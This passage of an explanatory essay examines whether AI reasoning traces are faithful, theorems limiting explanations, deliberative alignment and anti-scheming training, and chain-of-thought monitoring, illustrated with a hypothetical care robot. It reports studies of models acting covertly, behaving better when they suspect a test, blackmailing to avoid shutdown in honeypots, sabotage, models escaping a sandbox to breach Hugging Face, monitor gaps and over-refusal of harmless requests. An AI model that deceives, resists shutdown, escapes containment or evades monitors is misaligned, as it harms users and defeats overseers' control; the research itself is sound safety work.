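So the line influenced at least a quarter of the alerts. If the daughter's payment appears as a reason in the chain of thought for only 3 of the 60 alerts, or 5 per cent, the influence is mentioned at most a fifth as often as it should be. Bürger and colleagues would score this as 0.2, where 1 is the highest score. The calculation doesn't identify which of the 60 alerts the line caused, so it can show that the accounts as a group leave something out, but not that any particular account does.

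Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests depend on models being swayed by planted hints, and that newer models are getting better at ignoring them. Testers then find fewer switched answers to examine, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful than before.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) raise the other objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They say the models in the hint tests could have reached their answers without writing any reasoning, so the text could easily be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. They argue that when a task is too hard for the model to do without the chain of thought, the text has to contain the real work, and a reader can find out what the model is doing.

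### When the model needs its reasoning

Bürger and colleagues tested this argument on three difficult tasks: picking a patient's thyroid condition from ten possibilities, picking an illness from 48 after reading a medical interview, and picking an athlete's Olympic sport from 14. To find out whether the model needed its chain of thought, they made it answer immediately. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model then gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

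Next they deleted one fact from the case, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model answered correctly with and without it. They sampled a thousand or more chains of thought for each version. A second language model then recorded which facts the reasoning in each chain used. It didn't count facts that were merely repeated, because models often copy out all the patient's details at the start and then don't use most of them. The researchers labelled some of the chains themselves, and 93 to 95 per cent of their labels matched the second model's.

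In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers for which Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed a chain of thought. A field in the record called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. In the interview task, the patient's age and sex also affected answers, and the reasoning usually didn't mention this.

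One possible explanation was that the model did the hard part of the diagnosis in writing and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end. The researchers tested this for the two thyroid facts. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact, found the point at which its answer settled, and added the fact to the case while keeping the reasoning up to that point unchanged. If the fact affected the answer at the end, the answer should shift by roughly the full effect. It shifted by only about 7 per cent of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14 per cent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have gone through the reasoning. The fact changed what the model wrote, but readers could not detect it in the text. This is strong evidence against Emmons and colleagues' simple version of the rule, because the answers in these cases depended on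 the written reasoning, which still left out part of what had shaped it.

It's less clear what the finding means for misconduct. All the behaviour in the study was harmless, and a patient's sex is often proper to consider in a diagnosis, so there was nothing to hide. The largest of the four models had 31 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The researchers also had to assume that any fact with a sizeable effect on the answers was a key influence that the reasoning should mention. A model could get a perfect score by calling every fact influential.

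Bürger and colleagues still expect the chain of thought to reveal a model's misconduct if the misconduct takes many consecutive steps of reasoning about the same thing. If they are right, a care robot working out an elaborate plan to deceive the daughter would probably reveal the plan in its chain of thought. A slight tendency to report older patients more readily could be missing from it.

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about their largest models and found that none of them publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggests that the model's chain of thought is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

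### Explanations that help to predict

Mayne and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next, instead of looking for something the explanation leaves out. If a model's explanation gives a patient's age as the deciding factor in a diagnosis, reading it should help someone guess the model's diagnosis for a similar patient who is twenty years younger.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then saw a similar question with at most two details changed and guessed how the first model would answer it. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five different predictors and averaged their results.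 Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictor. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes.

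A plausible explanation might help even if the model had no knowledge of itself, because it reminds the reader why somebody would give that answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the outsiders', so nearly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

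Random variation in the models' answers doesn't account for most of the remaining mistakes. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to see how well a predictor could do if it always knew the most likely answer. For one of the two, a larger Qwen3 model, the best possible gain was 77.8 per cent, and the gain from the explanations was 35.6 per cent.

Between about 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one dilemma, a vehicle was heading for a group of pedestrians, and GPT-5.2 could let it go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle still meant going straight on,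 but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Not intervening when the numbers are equal is a reasonable justification for the first choice, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model dropped it when the sexes were swapped.

Explanations also helped least with such dilemmas. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, which suggests that asking a machine about its moral intent is a poor way to learn it. One possible reason is that a model has read many well-known principles that would justify either choice, so it can easily cite a good one that played no part in its decision. The models don't seem to be covering up prejudice in general, though. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

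These results are compatible with those of Bürger and colleagues, because an explanation can include the two most important facts, which helps the reader in most cases, but omit a third that decides some of the remaining cases. If the care robot says it sends alerts about heart tablets when the patient has missed two in a row, the daughter can predict most of its messages, but she won't know that it reports older patients more readily. Mayne and colleagues measured averages on short questions where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead, and they warn that this may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

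### How long a complete explanation has to be

Better methods might close some of these gaps, but a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a theorem about the length of such an explanation in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They conclude that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, its explanation cannot be both completely faithful and understandable to people.

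In words, the AI's average error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot fall below the complexity of the environment, apart from some small terms. As an inequality, it reads:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

- X is an input and Y is an output that the environment pairs with it, for example a request and a good reply. E means the average over such pairs.
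- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the AI gives this output for this input. Its inverse, 1/Q, is the perplexity, so −log Q is the log-perplexity. With logarithms to base 2, it counts bits and is small when the AI performs well.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to X. A fixed program must be able to calculate the AI's output probabilities from it as precisely as anyone likes.
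- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that any one character takes up. For plain English text, L is 7.
- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces Y when it is given X.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate how likely the AI is to give each output, and then construct a code with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. An output with probability Q needs a codeword of about −log Q bits. A program can reproduce the output from the explanation and the codeword, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces the output. The extra logarithm in the inequality mostly accounts for the bits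 needed to mark where the explanation ends.

For example, if the average complexity is a billion bits and the AI's error accounts for a tenth of it, the explanation has to account for the other 900 million bits, which is about 112 megabytes of text. The logarithmic term is only about 60 bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone who read English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so this explanation would take about 82 days to read. If the AI were less accurate and its error accounted for nine-tenths of the complexity, the explanation could be as short as 100 million bits, or about nine days of reading.

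The example also shows how much the result depends on the size of the output. The inequality uses the complexity of a single output, which can't be much greater than the output's length, because a program can always just contain a copy of the output. A complexity of a billion bits therefore needs an output of at least about 125 megabytes, roughly the size of two or three minutes of high-definition video. The care robot only chooses between sending an alert, giving a reminder and waiting, so the theorem requires hardly any explanation for one such choice. Suzuki and Wang note that the same argument covers explanations of a model's inner workings if its internal values count as part of the output, which makes the output much larger.

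They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so it is a hypothesis that the complexity is large where people use big models. If someone found a short program that could write as well as a language model, the problem would disappear. As evidence for the hypothesis, they point out that computers wrote poorly until very large models came along. The theorem would also imply little about the length of explanations if the error term were always close to the complexity, but they argue that this isn't true in general.

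A result in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) is more useful for a system like the care robot, which makes simple choices in a huge variety of situations. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. An explanation that matches the model on every possible input computes the same function, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for the model. Any significantly simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs. This would apply even to a robot with only three possible actions, if no short program could compute which one it takes in every situation.

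In one sense, engineers who have a model's code and parameters have a perfect explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion 8-bit parameters contains 56 billion bits. At the reading speed the paper assumes, these would take about 14 years to read, and the reader would then have to make sense of them.

### Explaining the part that matters

Neither theorem rules out a short explanation that is accurate for the cases it covers. Rao shows that an explanation of a limited range of cases can be far simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate within that range, which is also the idea behind LIME. By his theorem, a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere, but the mistakes might all concern situations that never arise, or they might concern the morning when the woman asks for silence. Someone therefore has to decide which cases the explanation must get right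 and then check those.

Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, since people usually can't change the environment and won't accept poor performance or unreadable explanations. They also want rules for AI to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave measuring partial faithfulness and finding its limits to later research.

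The woman wants to know whether her request for silence made any difference. An engineer could run the model a thousand times on that morning's facts with her request included, and a thousand times without it. If the alert goes out in 60 per cent of the runs either way, the runs don't support the statement "I took your privacy into account", however thoughtful the chain of thought sounds. The request might still have had some effect, if it caused alerts in some runs and prevented them in others. If the alert goes out in 60 per cent of the runs with her request and 90 per cent without it, the robot can truthfully tell her that asking for silence makes an alert less likely but doesn't rule it out.

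## Reasoning about rules and values before acting

The woman asks the care robot why it told her daughter only after it has sent the message. The robot might have acted differently if it had been required to write out its reasons first and address her request to keep quiet. Models that reason at length before answering do better at mathematics and programming, and many developers hoped that this reasoning would also make them safer.

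Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot's language model on examples in which a care robot considers privacy and health before it acts. Afterwards the robot sends fewer unwanted alerts, and its chain of thought usually mentions what the patient asked for. There are three possible explanations for the improvement:

- The written reasoning causes the better act. The model writes that she is a competent adult who asked for silence, and this text leads it to choose a reminder.
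- The training causes the better act. The examples changed the model so that it respects such requests, and it would do so even if it wrote nothing.
- The reasoning rationalises a choice the model has already made. The model settles on an act when it reads the situation, then writes something that supports it.

Training and rationalisation can go together, because training could change which act the model chooses while the written reasoning is still only a justification for that choice. If the written reasoning prevents the unwanted alerts, switching it off to make the robot faster would bring them back. If the training prevents them, the robot could skip the reasoning and behave just as well. If the reasoning is a rationalisation, a nurse who reads it sees a justification for the robot's choices but may not learn how the robot makes them.

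### How deliberative alignment works

The best-known way to train a model to reason about rules is deliberative alignment, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024. A developer could instead show the model the full rules with every request, but that makes it slow, and it may overlook the rule that matters. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out the usual procedure for getting the rules into the model itself:

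1. Developers write a specification and collect requests, some harmful and some harmless. They label each request with the part of the specification that applies to it.
2. They give a reasoning model each request together with the relevant rules. The model writes a chain of thought that applies the rules, followed by an answer.
3. Another model scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
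4. They delete the rules from these examples, which leaves the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. They train a model to produce the chain of thought and the answer from the request alone. Since this model doesn't see the rules, it has to learn them.
6. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers more requests, another model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

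The model that learns in step 5 can be the same one that wrote the examples or a weaker one.

Suppose the care robot's specification forbids it from sharing a competent patient's medical information against her wishes unless her life is in danger. In step 2, the model can read this rule. When the woman refuses her tablet, it no longer can, so it has to recall the rule and apply it: "She is competent and asked me to keep this private. One missed tablet is unlikely to kill her, so I should remind her and tell no one else." The model could fail to recall the rule, or recall it but misjudge the danger.

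The training examples always pair good reasoning with a good answer. If the robot behaves better afterwards, we can't tell from that alone whether the reasoning or the practice in giving good answers caused the improvement.

### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a large test of the method in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers were worried about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured something simpler, covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

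The researchers wrote a short specification whose first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Under other principles, the model must report violations, assume that a doubtful act is a violation, and refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. The last principle rules out rationalisations, including the argument that the ends justify the means. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of situations where there was an incentive to break rules in secret.

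The test situations were different ones that other researchers had built. These covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, including opportunities to sabotage work or deliberately do badly on a test.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

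Covert actions became about thirty times rarer. The improvement was much smaller in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT, where the rate of deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that it measured the two differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The second row of the table shows that the training also made both models mention tests more often, which complicates the results because a model may behave well because it recognises a test. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. The model acted covertly more often when they removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks.

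The extra mentions of being tested probably don't account for the whole improvement. Even if every one of them prevented a covert action, they would explain 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-percentage-point improvement and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4. But a model could respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them, just as the models in the hint tests followed hints without saying so. The problem may also be growing, since Apollo Research found that mentions of being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent in a separate training run aimed only at making a model more capable.

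The editing experiment is the most useful part of the study for choosing between the three explanations. The model's training was the same in both conditions and only the text differed, so the text must have influenced what the model did. But the edited passages were about whether the situation was a test, not about honesty. Making the same kind of edit to the passages that cite the specification would show whether the principles have a similar influence.

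The rare failures suggest that recalling a principle isn't always enough. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the specification, as one would expect if such reasoning normally prevents covert acts. In others, it reasoned about the specification and acted covertly anyway. In a few, it invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. After further training on skills such as programming, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and it treated the principles slightly more as suggestions.

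### Good answers with and without reasons

Researchers at Anthropic studied what the training examples should contain, using three honeypots, which are staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, a model that handles a company's email receives information that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two gave the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over all three scenarios.

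In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar temptations, keeping only those in which it resisted. The average rate at which it gave in to temptation fell only to 15 per cent.

They then produced new answers to such scenarios with an extra instruction. The most effective version was to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only answers in which the model resisted. These answers were more likely to discuss ethics and values, and training on them reduced the average to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much such data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

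This is good evidence that a model learns something from the reasons in its training examples that it doesn't learn from the acts alone. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instruction may have improved the answers in other ways. The first examples also included some ethical reasons. In one, the model refused to sabotage a competitor because that "would compromise my integrity".

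In another dataset, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, but the AI itself faces no temptation. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The AI explains the risks on both sides, citing an earlier automatic response that cut off 47,000 customers, and leaves the choice of limit to the people responsible for the grid. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples.

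The quality of the reasons in this dataset mattered a lot. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the trained model gave in to the honeypots in 19 per cent of runs, hardly better than before, so practice in talking about dilemmas wasn't enough.

If the same holds for the care robot, its manufacturer might reduce unwanted alerts by training it on conversations in which nurses ask for advice about patients' secrets, even if no example involves sending an alert.

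The reasons in these datasets were part of the visible answers, since the researchers had switched off the separate thinking that Claude can do before it replies. In the tests, the trained model still wrote out its options before acting. In one run it considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. The study therefore shows what to put in the training examples, but not whether the trained model would behave as well without writing out its reasons.

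Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only certain scenarios, that they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't think this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewards cheating. A good test score can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

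### Rules with and without their purposes

A developer can also teach a model the reasons behind its rules before it sees any examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned from general text, trained them on varied invented documents discussing a specification, and then trained them on example conversations.

In a small experiment, two models learned different values from the same examples because they had first read different explanations for them. The examples were conversations that taught both models to prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one model had read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then also preferred cheaper art and transport,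 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

For a more serious test, the researchers used a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They then gave two Qwen models the job of a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. The rates of harmful acts were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
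|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with chains of thought, as in the first training stage of deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on examples without chains of thought also worked better than training only on examples with chains of thought. So a model can become safer without imitating written deliberation, if it is trained on documents that explain the reasons for its rules. But when Qwen3 was trained on many more examples with chains of thought, it did about as well without the documents, and both versions came close to zero.

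Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, the same length as the second, added many detailed subrules. Both additions made the models behave better and made them less likely to reinterpret their safety rules to justify harm. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them this way in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explained values. For Qwen3 the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

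A care robot whose only rule is "Protect the patient's health" could use it to excuse almost any message to the patient's daughter. This is harder if the specification adds that the rule exists to help patients live as they choose, because the robot then needs a further argument for sending an alert the patient doesn't want.

Later work suggests that values learned this way can be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. A charter sets fair rules for choosing a crew and never mentions cost. The researchers trained a model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter's choice was not the most profitable one, the model still followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the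 researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, this fell to 13 per cent.

In conversation, both versions showed knowledge of the charter, and the two expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. Asking about their moral intent would have done little to distinguish the version that usually followed the charter from the one that usually didn't.

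In a related experiment, after reinforcement learning on cases in which the charter and profit agreed, a model reasoned in writing before choosing a crew. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They caution that their main experiments used one simple setting, usually with a single training run per condition, and that AI companies may have better methods.

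OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also reports discouraging results. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of invented scenarios in which AIs behave well. Most of the effect disappeared after the model was trained in reasoning, and on tests that involved carrying out tasks, it did no better than a model trained without the scenarios. On some tests, a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on text about good ones.

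By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's described fictional AIs and Anthropic's mostly discussed the principles Claude itself should follow. Reasons a model reads early in training may therefore last only if later training supports them, which would also fit what happened to the charter.

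Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report gains on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

### Whether the model has already decided

All these studies changed the training, and most of them also let the model reason before it acted. Other researchers have asked what the reasoning itself contributes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded from earlier work that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models. In one test, OpenAI found that Claude models were better at resisting attempts to get round their safety training when their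 reasoning was switched off.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined four models whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and at least 2,885 harmless ones, which it should answer. Four other models judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

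The researchers first recorded the model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. A simple statistical classifier used this state to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives refusals and other answers equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The first token was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in the visible text.

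But a decision may be predictable before the model has made it. Someone who knows a judge well may predict her verdict from the case file, even though she reaches it by working through the evidence. The researchers therefore also tested whether the later reasoning could change the decision.

They cut each chain of thought off after its first fifth and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, this formula measures how much they disagree:

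disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split four to four. If only one answer differs, it is 0.44. The average was below 0.2 for each of the four models, so more than half of the openings must have led to the same decision all eight times. The later reasoning rarely changed the outcome, but this test doesn't rule out that the first fifth of the reasoning had already determined it.

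The researchers compared the models with and without reasoning, taking 32 answers to each request in both conditions. For 70 to 97 per cent of requests, the majority decision was the same in both. Reasoning changed the majority decision for the rest, so it can't be pure rationalisation in every case. But the changes didn't make any of the models better overall. Three became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

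Finally, they looked for places where the reasoning appeared to reverse, for instance from "this might be dangerous" to "the user probably has a good reason". Such reversals appeared in 15 to 34 per cent of the chains of thought. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each reversal and 100 from just after it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the reversals had no statistically significant effect on the decision. The others nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurred, but rarely.

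Ri and colleagues also tested several kinds of safety training. One, STAR-1, resembles deliberative alignment because it uses 1,000 examples of reasoning from written policies. After this training, Qwen3-8B answered 41.0 per cent of harmful requests, down from 86.9 per cent, but it refused 45.5 per cent of harmless ones, up from 6.0 per cent. A care robot could likewise keep the woman's secret by never alerting anyone, but then it would also fail to report a patient who had collapsed.

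The study covers fairly small models and one kind of decision, whether to answer or refuse, which often takes little reasoning. The study did not test deception or long tasks. The OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment did, and in it, changing the text changed how o3 behaved.

Pathmanathan and Huang studied how weaker models learn deliberative alignment from stronger ones. They combined seven teacher models with six students, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, and gave the students harmful requests from three collections. When they sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually still came with reasoning.

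A student model's parameters and the request are the same in all eight runs, so if some answers are safe and others unsafe, the difference must come from the words the model generates. In these cases, the outcome can't have been fixed before the model started writing. However, the words that decided it might be in the answer rather than the reasoning.

The researchers also compared each student's internal state with that of the same model before the training. The states were more alike when the answer was unsafe, which suggests that the student had learned to reason in the new way while keeping some of its old behaviour. Choosing the least similar of the eight answers reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average, but it also lowered scores by about 8 per cent on a mathematics test and 11 per cent on a test of general knowledge. Choosing answers in this way still helped after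 reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning hadn't removed the problem.

### Telling the explanations apart

Training on good reasons has the strongest evidence so far as a cause of better conduct. In Anthropic's comparison, models improved much more when the training examples still showed good acts but gave different reasons for them. There is weaker evidence that models need to write the reasons down when they choose, and whether they need to may depend on the task. A model can recognise a request for a bomb recipe at once, but it may have to reason in writing to see that a helpful-looking step in a long task would deceive someone.

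To settle the question for the care robot, its manufacturer could vary the training and the writing separately. These invented figures show how often the robot might send an unwanted alert:

| | Writes its reasons, then acts | Acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on good acts alone | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on good acts with reasons | 10% | 15% |

In this table, putting reasons in the examples lowers the rate from 40 per cent to 15 per cent when the robot doesn't write the reasons down before acting. Writing them down lowers it by only 5 more percentage points, to 10 per cent. If the bottom right figure were 40 per cent instead, the reasons would help only when the robot wrote them out. Kutasov and colleagues compared rows like the last two, and Ri and colleagues compared the columns, but the two studies used different models and tests.

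Switching off the reasoning isn't a perfect comparison, since a model that has learned to reason first may behave oddly when it has to act at once. The manufacturer could therefore also edit the reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did. It could take runs in which the robot wrote "She asked me to keep this private, so I should not tell anyone", replace that sentence with "Her daughter has a right to know", and let the robot continue. If alerts became much more common, that would show that the text can change what the robot does. It wouldn't prove that the robot's own reasoning usually does so, because a model may treat a planted sentence as an instruction. If neither editing the reasoning nor switching it off changed how often the robot sent alerts, its remarks about her privacy would be a rationalisation, even if its training had taught it to respect her wishes.

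## Reading a system's reasoning to stop harmful acts

Even if the care robot's remarks about privacy are a rationalisation, someone else may be able to use them. The robot writes its reasoning perhaps a few seconds before it sends the message, so a nurse or a second program that reads the text in that time can hold the message back. This works even if the robot reasons badly, as long as its text shows what it is about to do and preferably why.

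### How a monitor halts an action

The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. It receives the woman's request, the robot's chain of thought, the proposed action and a description of what counts as misconduct, and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, software holds the action until a person decides whether to allow it.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, note that monitors commonly inspect a session only after it ends, when the harm may already have happened. A late monitor can't recall the message to the daughter, though it could prevent the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all of the model's internal work with tools, including its training runs. The monitor ranks its findings by urgency and pages the security team about the worst cases so that people can stop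 the work.

A monitor's threshold for flagging an action matters because most actions are harmless. Suppose a care company's robots propose 1,000 messages a day, of which 10 break a confidence. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 holds back about 59 messages, so the nurses must check about 50 harmless ones to find the 9. If they tire and approve everything, the monitor prevents nothing. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more breaches through.

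People can also ignore a correct alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

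### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one of them fails, the later ones no longer help.

| Condition | How it could fail in the care robot | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so | It works out whom to tell internally and writes nothing | The raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
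| People can read the text | The text shrinks into a private shorthand | A legibility score |
| The text is faithful | It discusses her health, although the daughter's payments decided the matter | Results from several faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches misconduct | The text mentions the payments, but the monitor thinks nothing of it | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitor |
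| The reasoning reveals more than the actions alone | The message already makes the breach obvious | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it |

The first condition covers how much a model relies on its written reasoning, as well as whether it writes any. Researchers have built models that reason in internal states instead of words, and a developer could also build one that still writes a chain of thought but relies on it less. Davies and Bearman therefore want outside experts to see relevant details of a model's design as well as its reasoning. They accept that developers have reason to be reluctant, because rivals could train their own models on the reasoning text and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

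Readability is already a practical problem. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the reasoning alone. Davies and Bearman propose having a language model, calibrated against human ratings, score the legibility of reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

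A monitor can fail even when the text is readable and faithful. It may be too weak or collude with the model it is supposed to watch. Biased reasoning can also mislead it without deliberate deception. For example, if the robot argues persuasively that a daughter has a right to know, the monitor may agree.

All five conditions presuppose that the monitor is switched on and reads everything relevant. Davies and Bearman leave this question out of their framework, but they note that testers have found gaps in what monitors cover. They cite an October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR, an independent evaluator.

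### What the reasoning adds to the actions

If a monitor checks only the care robot's actions, an alert sent after someone refuses a heart tablet looks like routine care. The robot's chain of thought might show a different reason for the alert, such as "The daughter pays for this service, so she should hear about it." Similarly, OpenAI notes that when a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone rarely show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to.

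To measure the difference, OpenAI used a set of tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra did a task, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, it might have to say whether a planted hint had influenced an answer, or whether Astra had cheated on a programming task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In its basic form, the score is:

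score = share of misconduct caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the misconduct and clears 90 per cent of the innocent cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. On average, the monitor did substantially better when given the reasoning, alone or with the actions, than when given the actions alone. It also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

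The ranking changed in a separate test, in which OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own services. Monitors that saw the actions did much better than one that saw only the reasoning. A specialised monitor that saw both missed almost no sabotage, but OpenAI had set it up to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms. These results favour reading both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's working system does.

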